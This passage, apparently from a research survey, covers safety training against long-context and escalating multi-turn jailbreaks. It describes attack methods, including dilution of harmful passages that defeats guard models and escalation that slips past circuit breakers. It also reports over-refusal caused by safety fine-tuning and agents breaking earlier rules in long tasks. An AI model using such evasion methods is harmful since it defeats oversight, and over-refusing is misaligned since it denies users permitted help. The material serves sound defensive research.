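The long text made its biggest difference on SALAD-Bench, even though the prompts there are short. Both models scored about 20 points higher after training on the complete version than on the short one. A likely reason is that removing the long text also removed harmful material. The short version dropped the planted statement along with the document, and it kept only the final conversation from each many-shot prompt. The complete version gave the models practice at noticing harmful content inside other text, which could also help them recognize a short, disguised request. A test of length alone would keep the harmful passages and delete only the harmless text around them.

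General ability held up well. Llama improved on short and long inputs, while Qwen lost half a point on short ones and gained 5.6 on long ones. However, none of these tests measures over-refusal, and people often have good reasons to ask about unpleasant documents. In one of the long-context safety tasks, the model reads a crime novel and has to say what the criminal did, how, and how they could escape the law. Only a refusal counts as safe, but a reader might ask the same questions to follow the plot, so some of the safety improvement could be over-refusal.

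Huang and colleagues also trained six models on LongSafety alone and compared their improvement on test tasks that resembled the training tasks with their improvement on tasks that didn't. All six improved more on the unfamiliar tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gained 12.0 points on the unfamiliar tasks and only 0.5 on the familiar ones. This is encouraging, but the unfamiliar tasks include the crime novels, where refusing is enough, and the familiar ones include medical questions that require knowledge.

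The gains also remained when the researchers raised the test limit to 64,000 and then 128,000 tokens. At the 128,000-token limit, the gains ranged from 1.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B. But raising the limit would not have lengthened the test questions, which average 41,900 tokens, so most of them must be well under 128,000.

### Short tests and long tests

Lu and colleagues' benchmark tests whether models can write safe replies, which is harder than choosing a safe answer from a list. It contains 1,543 requests about documents averaging 5,424 words. Crowd workers found the documents online and wrote three requests for each, and the researchers kept the one most likely to cause a safety problem. Each model received each request twice, once before the document and once after it, and passed a request only if both replies were safe. The automated judge was 92% accurate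 on a test set of 500 replies.

The researchers tested 16 models, which are now fairly old. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were safe on about 77% of cases, and the other fourteen scored between 12.3% and 53.0%. Every model was safe more often when it received the request without the document. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was safe on 74.2% of requests without the document and 13.4% with it.

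Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the long test requires two safe replies and the short one requires only one. With a 74.2% chance of a safe reply each time, and independent replies, Llama would pass 55% of cases even if the document had no effect. Its actual score is far lower, so the document made its replies less safe. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same calculation gives 81%, close to its actual 77.7%.

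Short-context scores were a poor guide to long-context scores among the eight open models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, ranked second on the short test and seventh on the long one. The rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.1 for the open models and about 0.9 for the eight closed models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A developer fine-tuning an open model therefore has more reason to run a long test as well.

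Models were also safer on some tasks than others. They gave safe replies in 46.3% of question-answering cases on average, but in fewer than 30% when the request was to write something new, brainstorm, summarize or rewrite. Huang and colleagues' training set consists largely of questions and answers, so it may not cover the tasks on which models were least safe.

### Length, relevance and dilution

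A document could weaken refusal because it is long, or because its subject makes a harmful request look more natural. Lu and colleagues tried to separate these effects by replacing the original documents in 400 cases with random words or unrelated documents of the same length. All four models were least safe with the original, relevant documents. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects.

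They then cut 200 longer documents down to their most relevant paragraphs and gradually added the rest. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words, but hardly changed after that. The Llama models kept getting worse as the text grew. Relevant content seems to have caused most of the drop in safety for the GPT models, while length also made the Llama models less safe.

A harmful passage also takes up a smaller share of a longer input, which could make it harder to notice. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) studied this dilution in guard models, separate classifiers that check text for harmful content. When the researchers surrounded a harmful passage with neutral encyclopedia text, the average detection rate fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at about 32,000. When they filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage, so that there was no dilution, the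 rate fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Dilution seems to account for most of the decline, but many copies are easier to notice than one, which could have hidden some of the effect of length.

The balance may differ for prompts full of examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that context length was the main factor in many-shot failures at up to 128,000 tokens.

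Assistants with good refusal training can still refuse openly harmful requests buried in long contexts. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed such requests inside contexts of up to 64,000 tokens and tested 15 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average share of safe replies fell only from 100% to 95%, although Gemini 3 Flash's share fell to 55%. Context length alone therefore looks like a fairly small problem for most of these models. The documents in Lu and colleagues' benchmark weakened safety more, perhaps because they gave the requests a plausible setting, though the models tested were also older.

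### Longer inputs without longer training examples

Short training examples might be enough to protect a model on long inputs if length isn't the main difficulty. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) report some evidence for this in *Constitutional adapters*. They trained adapters, small sets of additional weights, on artificial conversations and stories in which an AI follows a written set of principles. These documents averaged only about 2,500 tokens, and none contained a harmful request. They also trained a second adapter on similar documents without the ethical content and subtracted it from the first to isolate the effect of the principles.

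Lowet and Kurzeja tested the result by inserting increasing amounts of text from old books between the operator's opening instructions and an attack. With little inserted text, a safety instruction at the start worked about as well as the adapter. With enough text, the model did worse with the instruction than without it, while the adapter kept its advantage over an undefended model. They attribute this to the adapter acting on every token, while an instruction gets further away as the prompt grows.

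This is a good explanation for why the instruction failed, but it doesn't fully explain why the adapter worked. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights that act on every token, yet the fine-tuned Llama models still became less safe as Lu and colleagues added text. The content of the training documents probably matters as well. On the main test model, however, the adapters raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made coding and tool use somewhat worse.

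### Agents with long histories

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can produce a very long input by itself because its earlier actions and their results stay in the context. It may then break a rule from much earlier in the context, even when no one is attacking it. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this happened at a rate of 11.5% with GPT-5.5 in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*.

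Training seems to help models stay aligned during long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions as tasks went on, and that training one of them to remember better kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no lengths or failure rates, so it is hard to tell how much longer the model stayed aligned or whether it still fails eventually.

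Shen and colleagues show mathematically when eventual failure is certain. If $h_t$ is the agent's hazard rate at step $t$, in the same sense as for conversations earlier, the chance that it is still safe after $T$ steps is at most

$$\exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t\right)$$

If the sum of the hazards grows without limit, the chance of staying safe goes to zero, but failure can still take a very long time. For example, if the hazard at step $t$ is $0.01/t$, the sum grows without limit, yet the agent has about an 87% chance of staying safe for a million steps. Training that makes the hazard fall fast enough could suffice in practice even if it never rules out failure.

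Other researchers train a separate monitor instead of changing the agent. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model to predict harm from the first part of a task. The guard improved average protection by 15.9 percentage points over other guards. *TRACE*, a detector unrelated to the preference-training method of the same name, condenses the whole history of a task into a summary of its risks. It improved accuracy by up to 12.6 points over strong alternatives. These monitors could stop an agent that has forgotten a rule, but they don't make the agent less likely to forget it.

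The longest inputs remain largely untested. Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of no more than 32,000 tokens, far below the largest context windows, and even their 128,000-token setting included many shorter inputs. Hadeliya and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano with 800,000 tokens of padding, but they did no training, and the model had also become much worse at harmless tasks. A useful test of safety training at that length would therefore have to check that the model can still do harmless tasks. It would also have to record when an agent refuses, because a small share of the refusals in Hadeliya and colleagues' experiments came only after the agent had started work, when it might already have gathered information or used its tools.

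## Building training conversations that escalate

Escalating conversations don't have to be long. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, and the successful attacks averaged between about 2,600 and 5,300 tokens. A developer can feasibly train on thousands of conversations of that size. Making them realistic is harder, as is deciding at which turn the model should have stopped helping.

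Four datasets show how researchers have built training conversations that escalate. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced SafeMTData, the smallest, in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*. Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) built 11,200 preference pairs in *Red Queen*. Rahman and colleagues released XGuard-Train, which has about 30,000 conversations. The most recent is the corpus that Miah, Anika and colleagues made for *TRACE*, a defence that trains a model to reason about the whole conversation before each reply. This TRACE is unrelated to the two methods of the same name described earlier.

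### From a harmful goal to a finished conversation

Researchers start with a list of harmful goals, usually drawn from existing safety datasets. Jiang and colleagues took questions in 14 categories of harm, grouped similar ones together, and kept 100 representative goals per category, which they checked by hand. Rahman and colleagues sampled 10,000 goals across 13 risk categories and made about three conversations for each. The *TRACE* corpus covers only 300 goals, 120 of them reserved for the final tests, but has about 13 conversations per goal, so it has less variety in goals but more in the ways users pursue each one.

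A language model then plays the user and tries to lead the conversation toward the goal. In the simplest version, which Ren and colleagues call self-talk, this attacker model writes both sides. They expected this to work because models learn from similar data and so tend to answer the same question in similar ways. That seems reasonable for the harmless opening turns, but later the attacker model may write a compliant reply where the target model would hesitate or refuse. As an optional step, Ren and colleagues revised the conversation after seeing the target model's replies.

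Jiang and colleagues used 40 scripted scenarios in which the user claims to be preventing harm, and inserted each goal into the scripts. The target model wrote only the final reply. Their preference set has 20 pairs for each scenario in each of 14 harm categories, so each script appears 280 times. A model trained on this set could learn the 40 scripts without learning much about escalation in general.

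XGuard-Train and the *TRACE* corpus come from live conversations, in which the attacker responds to what the target wrote. For XGuard-Train, Rahman and colleagues ran one attack method against three target models. For *TRACE*, Miah and colleagues ran five published methods, with three pairings of attacker and target.

An automated judge then decides which replies are harmful, and its mistakes can end up in the training data. When Jiang and colleagues compared four existing judges with human labels on 100 replies, three of the judges missed between 72% and 100% of the harmful ones. Many harmful replies came with a warning, such as a note that the plan was fictional, which led the judges to rate them as safe. With new instructions, two language models used as judges each missed only 6%. A missed reply is simply left out of a dataset made only of successful attacks, but a dataset that keeps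 the replies its judge rates as harmless would include it as an example of good behaviour.

The last step for the adversarial conversations is supplying safe replies. Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B write them. For XGuard-Train, a language model received the conversation and its harmful final reply, then wrote a replacement that explained the problem, refused, and fit naturally into the conversation. By contrast, *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), which covers conversations with images, includes refusals written by GPT-4o that all begin with "I'm sorry". A fixed opening is a clear pattern for the model to learn, but any sensitive word may easily trigger it. The standing instructions in the *TRACE* training examples forbid such openings and tell the model to offer a related, harmless alternative if there is one.

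The table compares the finished datasets. The benign share is the proportion of harmless conversations in each dataset before a developer mixes in other data.

| Dataset | Source of attacks | Turns | Safe replies | Benign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData (1,680 conversations) | One method, with self-talk | 5.08 on average | Refusals | None |
| Red Queen (11,200 pairs) | 40 scripted scenarios | 3 to 5 | Written by Llama 3.1 405B | None |
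| XGuard-Train (30,695 conversations) | One method, three live targets | 5.10 on average, normally 7 at most | A language model's rewrite of the final reply | None |
| *TRACE* corpus (7,000 conversations) | Five methods, three attacker–target pairs | Varies by method, with limits of 3 to 10 in the test versions | Refusals where the annotator chose to decline, otherwise the target's own replies | 43% |

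Rahman and colleagues report an average conversation length for SafeMTData that is slightly above the limit of five user messages Ren and colleagues set in their attack experiments. Either the dataset contains some longer conversations or the two groups counted differently.

These training conversations are short. If the limits for the *TRACE* training data were similar to those in its tests, all four datasets together could contain no attack that continues past about the tenth turn. Salmani and Lewis found that replies continued to get worse between the sixth turn and the fifty-first.

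### Choosing the turn at which to stop

Suppose the attacker has produced a six-turn conversation with the assistant from the earlier example, which must never give away the ending of a detective novel. The developer has to label each turn. Early in the novel, the reader learns that two of the guests had keys to the library. One of them is the murderer, whom the police take away before the last chapter.

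| Turn | User's question | Refuse from the start | Refuse only at the end | Stop when the answer would reveal the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who is staying at the house? | Refuse | Help | Help |
| 2 | Which guests had quarrelled with the victim? | Refuse | Help | Help |
| 3 | Which of those had a key to the library? | Refuse | Help | Help |
| 4 | Does the detective suspect either of those two? | Refuse | Help | Answer in general terms |
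| 5 | Which of the two is missing from the last chapter? | Refuse | Help | Refuse |
| 6 | So who was the murderer? | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Refusing the opening question would protect the ending, but it would also turn away ordinary readers, any of whom might ask it. If one person in a thousand who asks it goes on to try to get the ending, the assistant refuses 999 ordinary readers to stop that one. The training data may also be inconsistent, because ordinary conversations about novels will include the same question with a helpful answer. The model can't tell the two kinds of conversation apart at the first turn, so it can only become more suspicious of everyone.

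Refusing only at the end has the opposite problem. Five of the six labels train the model to help, including the fifth, where a helpful answer reveals the murderer. The model learns to refuse a question the user no longer needs to ask. Someone who never asks it directly would get the ending without being refused.

Under the remaining rule, the model refuses at the point where a normal, helpful answer would itself do the harm. Miah and colleagues apply a version of this rule in *TRACE*. Their annotator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the conversation up to a given user message and assigns a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 means the request is harmless, even if the subject is sensitive, and the model should answer fully. A score of 3 means the conversation is heading toward harm but the current question can still be answered safely, so the model should give limited, general help. At 4 or 5,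 the model should decline.

The fourth question about the novel would probably score 3. The assistant could say that the detective suspects nearly everyone at some point, which is true of most detective novels and gives nothing away. Under the *TRACE* rules, a flat refusal would be an overreaction. The fifth question would score at least 4 because any accurate answer reveals the ending, even though the question looks milder than the sixth.

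This rule seems clearly better than the other two, but it is harder to apply because someone has to judge where a conversation turned harmful, and sensible people could disagree about the fourth question. An annotator who had read all six questions could also easily find the first suspicious in hindsight. The *TRACE* annotator avoids this by scoring each point in the conversation separately, without seeing the later messages.

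Red Queen and XGuard-Train both put the refusal in the final reply. In XGuard-Train, the refusal replaces the first fully harmful reply, because the attack stops as soon as the judge gives a reply a 5, the top score for harm. But a reply that scores 4 already contains prohibited content, even though it doesn't give the user everything. In one successful attack that Rahman and colleagues print in full, the three replies score 3, 4 and 5, so rewriting only the last would leave the reply that scored 4 in the conversation.

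*MUSE* (2025) describes a way to catch such replies earlier. Its attacker explores many continuations from each point in a conversation, and the researchers average the risk scores of those continuations. If a turn's average passes a threshold, they add that turn to the preference data alongside the fully successful attacks. The model's original reply becomes the rejected answer, and its own safer rewrite becomes the preferred one.

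This method starts correcting the model before the final turn, but it uses hindsight. An innocent question, like the one about who is staying at the house, can still be a good starting point for an attack. The rewrite doesn't have to be a refusal, which limits the damage if the method picks out an innocent question.

### Turning one conversation into several examples

A conversation of $T$ turns contains $T$ points at which the model has to reply, and each can become a training example. If $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ is the assistant's original reply, the history at that turn is

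$$h_t = (u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, u_t)$$

The developer pairs this history with the reply the model should have given, $y_t$. The supervised loss for the whole conversation is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid h_t)$$

The six questions about the novel give six training examples. The first contains only the opening question and its reply. The sixth contains all six questions and replies, but the loss covers only the last reply, and everything before it is context. Miah and colleagues split their conversations this way and also compute the loss on the reasoning the model writes before each reply.

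Splitting requires more computation because the model reads the early turns repeatedly. Six examples contain $1+2+3+4+5+6 = 21$ turns, compared with 6 in the original conversation. A developer could avoid most of the extra computation by processing the conversation once and computing the loss on all six replies together, but each reply would then be both the answer the model learns and part of the history for later turns. Separate examples allow the two to differ. The model can learn to refuse from the fifth example, while the sixth keeps the original bad answer in its history so that the model learns what to do next.

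The split also affects the balance of the data. Under the last rule in the table, the six examples consist of three helpful answers, one cautious answer and two refusals, so even an adversarial conversation trains the model to be helpful. If the refusal comes only at the end, there are five answers and one refusal. Using every turn also gives long conversations more weight than short ones. The supervised stage of *TRACE* used about 12,500 examples from a pool of 6,400 adversarial and ordinary conversations. That is fewer than two per conversation, so it must have used only some of the examples a full split would produce.

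Examples from the same conversation are nearly identical, so it is important to separate training from test data before splitting conversations into examples. Otherwise the model could train on the first five turns of a conversation and then be tested on the sixth. Miah and colleagues avoid this by assigning each harmful goal to either training or testing.

A developer who leaves an unsafe reply in the history and computes the loss on every assistant reply trains the model to give the harmful answer just before training it to refuse. This is a risk with XGuard-Train because the rewriting step leaves the earlier replies as they are. A developer who uses the dataset should either check those replies or exclude them from the loss.

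It is more useful to keep the unsafe reply in the history but exclude it from the loss. The model then learns that it can stop after conceding something, which matters because no model will catch every escalation in time. Ackerman and Panickssery similarly trained their model to break a pattern of bad examples by computing the loss only on the final response. The scoring instructions for *TRACE* account for earlier concessions by having the annotator consider whether the assistant's previous replies have already moved toward harm.

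Replacing the unsafe reply with a refusal makes the history cleaner but can make the conversation incoherent. If the assistant declines to say which guest is missing from the last chapter, a real user would probably rephrase the question, argue, or give a reason for asking, rather than continue as though it had answered. To capture these reactions, the developer has to restart the conversation after the refusal and let the attacker respond.

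The conversations in Red Queen and XGuard-Train end with the refusal, so they can't teach the model how to handle a second attempt. A model trained on them might refuse the first request well and then give in to a slightly different one. The *TRACE* scoring instructions treat repeated rephrasing after refusals as a strong sign of bad intent, which gives the model some guidance for the turns that follow.

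Even with perfect labels, a mismatch remains because the histories contain other models' replies. The model in training might have answered differently at the second turn and ended up in a different conversation. Reinforcement learning over whole conversations can address this because the model trains on histories that include its own replies.

### Adding harmless conversations

If every five-turn conversation in the training data ends in a refusal, a model can do well in training by learning to refuse at the fifth turn, whatever the request. SafeMTData, Red Queen and XGuard-Train contain no counterexamples, so the developer has to add them from other data. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from about 14% to 57% in one test.

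Rahman and colleagues mixed both SafeMTData and XGuard-Train with a general instruction dataset in a 1:2 ratio, which, taken in the order they give, means one part general data to two parts safety data. The general data should help the model stay useful, but it weakens the link between late turns and refusal only if it includes enough long conversations. Graf and colleagues observed that open training mixtures consist mainly of single-turn examples.

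The *TRACE* corpus contains 4,000 adversarial conversations and 2,400 ordinary ones on non-sensitive subjects. The ordinary conversations, taken from public collections with their original replies, teach the model that a conversation can go on for several turns without becoming dangerous. But if they were the only harmless data, sensitive subjects would still appear almost exclusively in attacks.

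Another 600 conversations fill part of that gap. Each ends with a request that resembles a harmful one but that a language model has confirmed a safe assistant should answer. The researchers generated up to three earlier turns that lead gradually to that request. A comparable conversation about the novel might begin with the same questions about the guests and the library keys, then end by asking how the author researched old locks. The early turns look like the start of an attack, so the model's response has to depend on where the conversation went. The researchers use these examples in the later, reinforcement learning stage of training.

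Still, they make up less than 9% of the corpus and have at most four user messages each. By the sixth or seventh turn, a conversation in the corpus on a sensitive subject will almost always be an attack. The model could therefore become too suspicious of people who have good reasons to spend a long time on a difficult subject, such as a nurse asking about overdoses.

Longer harmless conversations are easy to produce if the turns don't have to depend on one another. Graf and colleagues start with a real request and have GPT-4.1 generate other user messages from it, each independently, as either paraphrases or related questions. They combine these into a conversation of two to eight user messages, with the original request last, and have a model write the replies. Because the original request comes last, preference training can still use any existing pair of better and worse answers to it.

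Stacked conversations work well as general conversational practice. Graf and colleagues compared them with a mixture that also included self-talk, in which a model playing the user could ask for clarification or build on an earlier answer. After supervised fine-tuning with 10,000 added conversations, the model trained on stacked data alone had a win rate of 24.1% against a strong model's single-turn replies, compared with 20.7% for the mixture. Adding stacked conversations to preference training also raised the win rate of the model's later replies against its own single-turn replies from 35.0% to 41.2%. The model's scores on separate tests of instruction-following and knowledge hardly changed, so this approach avoided the main drawback they found with supervised fine-tuning.

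But stacking can't teach a model to notice gradual drift, and Graf and colleagues designed it to avoid drift. If $s$ is the original request and $u_1, \ldots, u_k$ are the messages generated from it, then for a given type of message their joint probability is simply

$$P(u_1, \ldots, u_k \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(u_i \mid s)$$

The product is the same in any order, so shuffling the messages before the model writes its replies gives an equally likely conversation. In an escalating dialogue, each message depends on the replies before it, and the order of the messages carries much of the meaning. The question about which guest is missing from the last chapter reveals the murderer only because earlier answers have narrowed the suspects to two. The user in a stacked conversation never uses an earlier answer this way.

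If all the harmless data consists of stacked conversations, users build on earlier replies only in the attacks, and a model can learn to treat any conversation where they do so as an attack. Yet ordinary users often build on earlier replies, such as when they ask for more detail or follow up on something surprising. The ordinary conversations in the *TRACE* corpus, some of which come from logs of real users, should reduce this risk, although they avoid sensitive subjects. These datasets largely lack long, harmless conversations in which a user asks increasingly specific questions about a sensitive subject, with a good reason for each.

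## Three ways to train on escalating conversations

A developer who has collected escalating conversations and written safe replies for them can use supervised fine-tuning, preference training, or representation training. Representation training changes the model's internal state while it processes harmful text, so that a harmful reply breaks down partway through. In *X-Boundary*, Lu and colleagues tried all three methods with the same set of escalating conversations. Each made attacks less successful, but some methods made the model refuse far more harmless requests than others did.

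### Imitating safe replies

The supervised loss is the negative log-likelihood of the safe reply, $-\log P(y \mid h)$, where $h$ is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message. The first few words of a refusal make the rest fairly easy to predict, so the model mainly has to learn when to begin one. It can lower the loss by using any cue that predicts refusals in the training data, including surface cues such as a sensitive word or a late turn. The loss includes no unsafe reply for comparison, so the model gets no direct information about what to avoid.

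This probably explains much of the over-refusal that Lu and colleagues found after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData. The average over-refusal rate on four tests rose from 9% to 37%, even though they had mixed in two ordinary conversations for every adversarial one. Mistral 7B's score on a coding test also fell, from 34.8% to 27.4%. Some of this damage may come from the learning rate, which was 50 times higher than in their DPO training.

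### Comparing a safe reply with an unsafe one

Direct preference optimization adds the missing comparison. If $y^+$ is the safe reply and $y^-$ the unsafe one, the loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid h)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities.

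Both fractions equal 1 at the start, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the safe reply four times as likely as before and the unsafe reply a quarter as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.4, the loss falls to about 0.29. It would fall by the same amount if the safe reply became half as likely and the unsafe one a thirty-second as likely, because the fractions affect the loss only through their ratio, which is 16 in both cases. DPO can therefore make the preferred behaviour less likely than it was before training, as Arora and colleagues observed.

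Both replies follow the same history, so the history alone doesn't show which is better. But if the better reply is always a refusal, the model can still learn to prefer refusals in general. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, DPO raised Llama 3 8B's average refusal rate on harmless requests to 27%, lower than with supervised fine-tuning but nearly three times the original rate.

The developer must also choose which turns the pairs come from. Pairs taken only from the last turn have the same weakness as labels that refuse only at the end, because the model can still give the harmful answer one turn earlier. Pairs from intermediate turns can correct those earlier replies.

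MUSE-D, the defence in *MUSE*, uses both. For each successful attack, the researchers take the finished conversation and add the original harmful question in plain words, which teaches the model to refuse a direct request after a long build-up. At risky intermediate turns, they keep the user's own indirect message, so the model also practises on questions that look harmless by themselves. It is hard to tell how many intermediate turns they included, because they describe a turn's risk as the average of scores that are either 0 or 1 but give the threshold as 5, which no such average could reach.

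The researchers report up to 24% lower attack success than with standard DPO. They made the training data by attacking Llama 3 8B, then trained three models on that data. The table gives attack success rates in percent before training, after standard DPO, and after MUSE-D, in that order.

| Model | Chain of Attack | ActorAttack | MUSE's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 14.0 / 4.0 / 1.0 | 36.0 / 3.5 / 1.5 |
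| Llama 3 70B | 11.0 / 3.5 / 3.0 | 13.0 / 4.5 / 4.0 | 44.5 / 7.0 / 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.0 / 20.0 / 16.5 | 57.0 / 38.5 / 14.5 | 78.5 / 54.5 / 47.5 |

The 24% is a difference in percentage points, from 38.5% to 14.5% for Qwen2.5 7B against ActorAttack, or a relative reduction of 62%. It is the largest of the nine differences; the others range from 0.5 to 7 points, and the median of all nine is 2. MUSE-D did better every time, so its advantage is probably real, but it is usually small. The description of the experiment also doesn't specify which pairs the standard DPO model was trained on. If they differed in number or quality as well as in which turns they came from, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of intermediate turns.

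The results for Qwen2.5 7B also suggest that preference training depends heavily on the histories in the pairs. Those histories contained Llama 3 8B's replies. The success rate of MUSE's own attack fell from 44.5% to 5.5% on the larger Llama model, but the attack still succeeded against Qwen almost half the time. Qwen's weaker starting point may be part of the reason, but it was also learning to correct another model's mistakes in conversations it might never have produced. The tests of ability covered mathematics, knowledge and conversation, but not over-refusal. They showed little loss, although Llama 3 8B's conversation score dropped from 7.14 to 6.71 out of 10.

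### Judging a reply by how the conversation ends

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, make a more general argument against training only on the last turn. They point out that harm builds up over a conversation, and that a model trained only on final turns will face a different mix of situations in use. Their alternative is to judge a reply by its consequences. They take a history $s$ from some turn and obtain two replies to it, $r$ and $r'$. An attacker model continues each version of the conversation to the end, and a reward model scores the two endings, $R$ and $R'$, for both safety and helpfulness. The loss is

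$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTSA}} = \left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r' \mid s)}\right) - (R - R')\right]^2$$

where $\eta$ controls how far the model moves in each round of training. (The published formula squares only the reward difference, but the researchers describe a least-squares fit, which means squaring the whole expression.)

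Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the endings score 0.9 and 0.2. The loss reaches zero when the odds of giving the first reply instead of the second have grown by a factor of $e^{0.7}$, or about 2. If the endings score the same, the loss is zero when the odds haven't changed.

This partly solves the problem of judging intermediate turns in hindsight. "Who is staying at the house?" can begin an attack, but if every reasonable answer leads to similar endings, training doesn't teach the model to stop answering it. In contrast, a detailed answer to the fourth question, about whom the detective suspects, might often lead to the murderer's name a few turns later, while a general one doesn't. However, a single ending also depends on luck, because a careless reply can look safe if the attacker happens to ask a clumsy question later.

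Guo and colleagues trained two older models, Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B, for three rounds on conversations of at most five turns. Each round used 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, and they trained the attacker alongside the target. The final attacker's success rate on Zephyr fell from 74.5% to 42.5% after one round of training, 30.5% after two and 23.5% after three. Its success rate on Llama 2 fell from 50.5% to 24.0% over the three rounds.

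Two other attack methods also succeeded less often against Zephyr. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and Red Queen's fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. The researchers call these out-of-domain tests, but they had taught their attacker four broad strategies based on existing multi-turn methods, so these attacks may not have been entirely new to Zephyr.

The effect on over-refusal is unclear. In their main results, Zephyr's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, falls from 28.3% to 23.1%, but they also report a 5.62% increase in wrongful refusals. Their direct comparison with last-turn training measures computation. Their method used 34% fewer training tokens, but generating the endings made the total about 20% higher. The argument for training on intermediate turns is convincing, but neither this study nor *MUSE* shows how much of the improvement comes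 from those turns.

### Making harmful replies break down

Supervised and preference training change which replies are likely, while representation training targets the internal states that produce them. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3 8B) that depends on the token and the text before it. Each list can be treated as a direction in space. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

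Circuit breakers, a method that Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, credit to Zou and colleagues, start with harmful requests and harmful replies to them. The developer runs each example through the model in training and through a frozen copy, then compares their internal states over the reply:

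$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{break}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(R_{\text{ref}}(h, y^-),\; R_\theta(h, y^-)\right)\right)$$

$R$ stands for the states at chosen layers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The two models are identical at the start, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. When training has turned the state by 60 degrees, the loss is 0.5. At 90 degrees it is zero and no longer pushes the state further away. By then, the later layers no longer receive a state from which they can continue the harmful text, and the reply turns into a refusal or nonsense. Another loss keeps the states for ordinary text close to their original values.

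This method responds to the harmful reply itself, so in principle it should work however the user phrases the request. It comes close on single prompts, where Zou and colleagues reported an average success rate of 3.8% for a range of unfamiliar attacks. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated escalating dialogues of up to ten turns, 54.2% succeeded against the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the original model.

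To find out why, they trained a classifier only on single-turn examples to tell harmful replies from harmless ones by the model's internal states. It was more than 99% accurate on new examples of the same kind. They then took the final harmful reply from each of five successful escalating conversations and varied how much of the conversation came before it, keeping the reply's wording fixed. As they included more turns, the classifier generally labeled less of the reply as harmful, often with a sharp drop after just one earlier turn was added. When they replaced the whole conversation with a direct request for the same content, the classifier labeled much more of the reply as harmful.

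The same words therefore produce different internal states depending on what precedes them. A sentence naming the murderer looks like a spoiler after a blunt request for the novel's ending, but more like ordinary conversation about a book after five friendly questions about guests and library keys. The researchers suggest that each message in an escalating dialogue does little to move the model out of its "benign" region, and by the end the history contains everything the model needs to write the harmful reply. Training on single turns has taught the circuit breaker to respond in a different region.

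Dividing the conversation into turns seems to matter little, since presenting the whole history as one message gave nearly the same result. The model's earlier replies made its final reply look more benign in some conversations but had much less effect in others. The explanation fits the defence's failure, but the detailed analysis covers only five conversations and one style of attack. The classifier also had to choose between two labels it had learned from single turns, so it may have been responding to something other than harmfulness.

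More recent work suggests that a model's internal states still indicate when a conversation is harmful. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three models and three attack methods in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They measured internal states at the end of the user's message instead of over the reply, and derived directions that distinguish harmful from harmless conversations. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as they went on, especially when the model had the full history. But these directions were only weakly related to the ones that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones. A model may therefore represent a conversation as harmful without this leading it to refuse.

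These results are compatible with those of Bullwinkel and colleagues if escalating conversations differ from harmless ones in ways that single-turn examples don't reveal. Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that part of the trend may arise simply because later messages state the harmful aim more openly. Their evidence is correlational and they don't test a defence, so it is uncertain whether training could teach a model to use the information to refuse.

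### Separating harmful states from harmless ones

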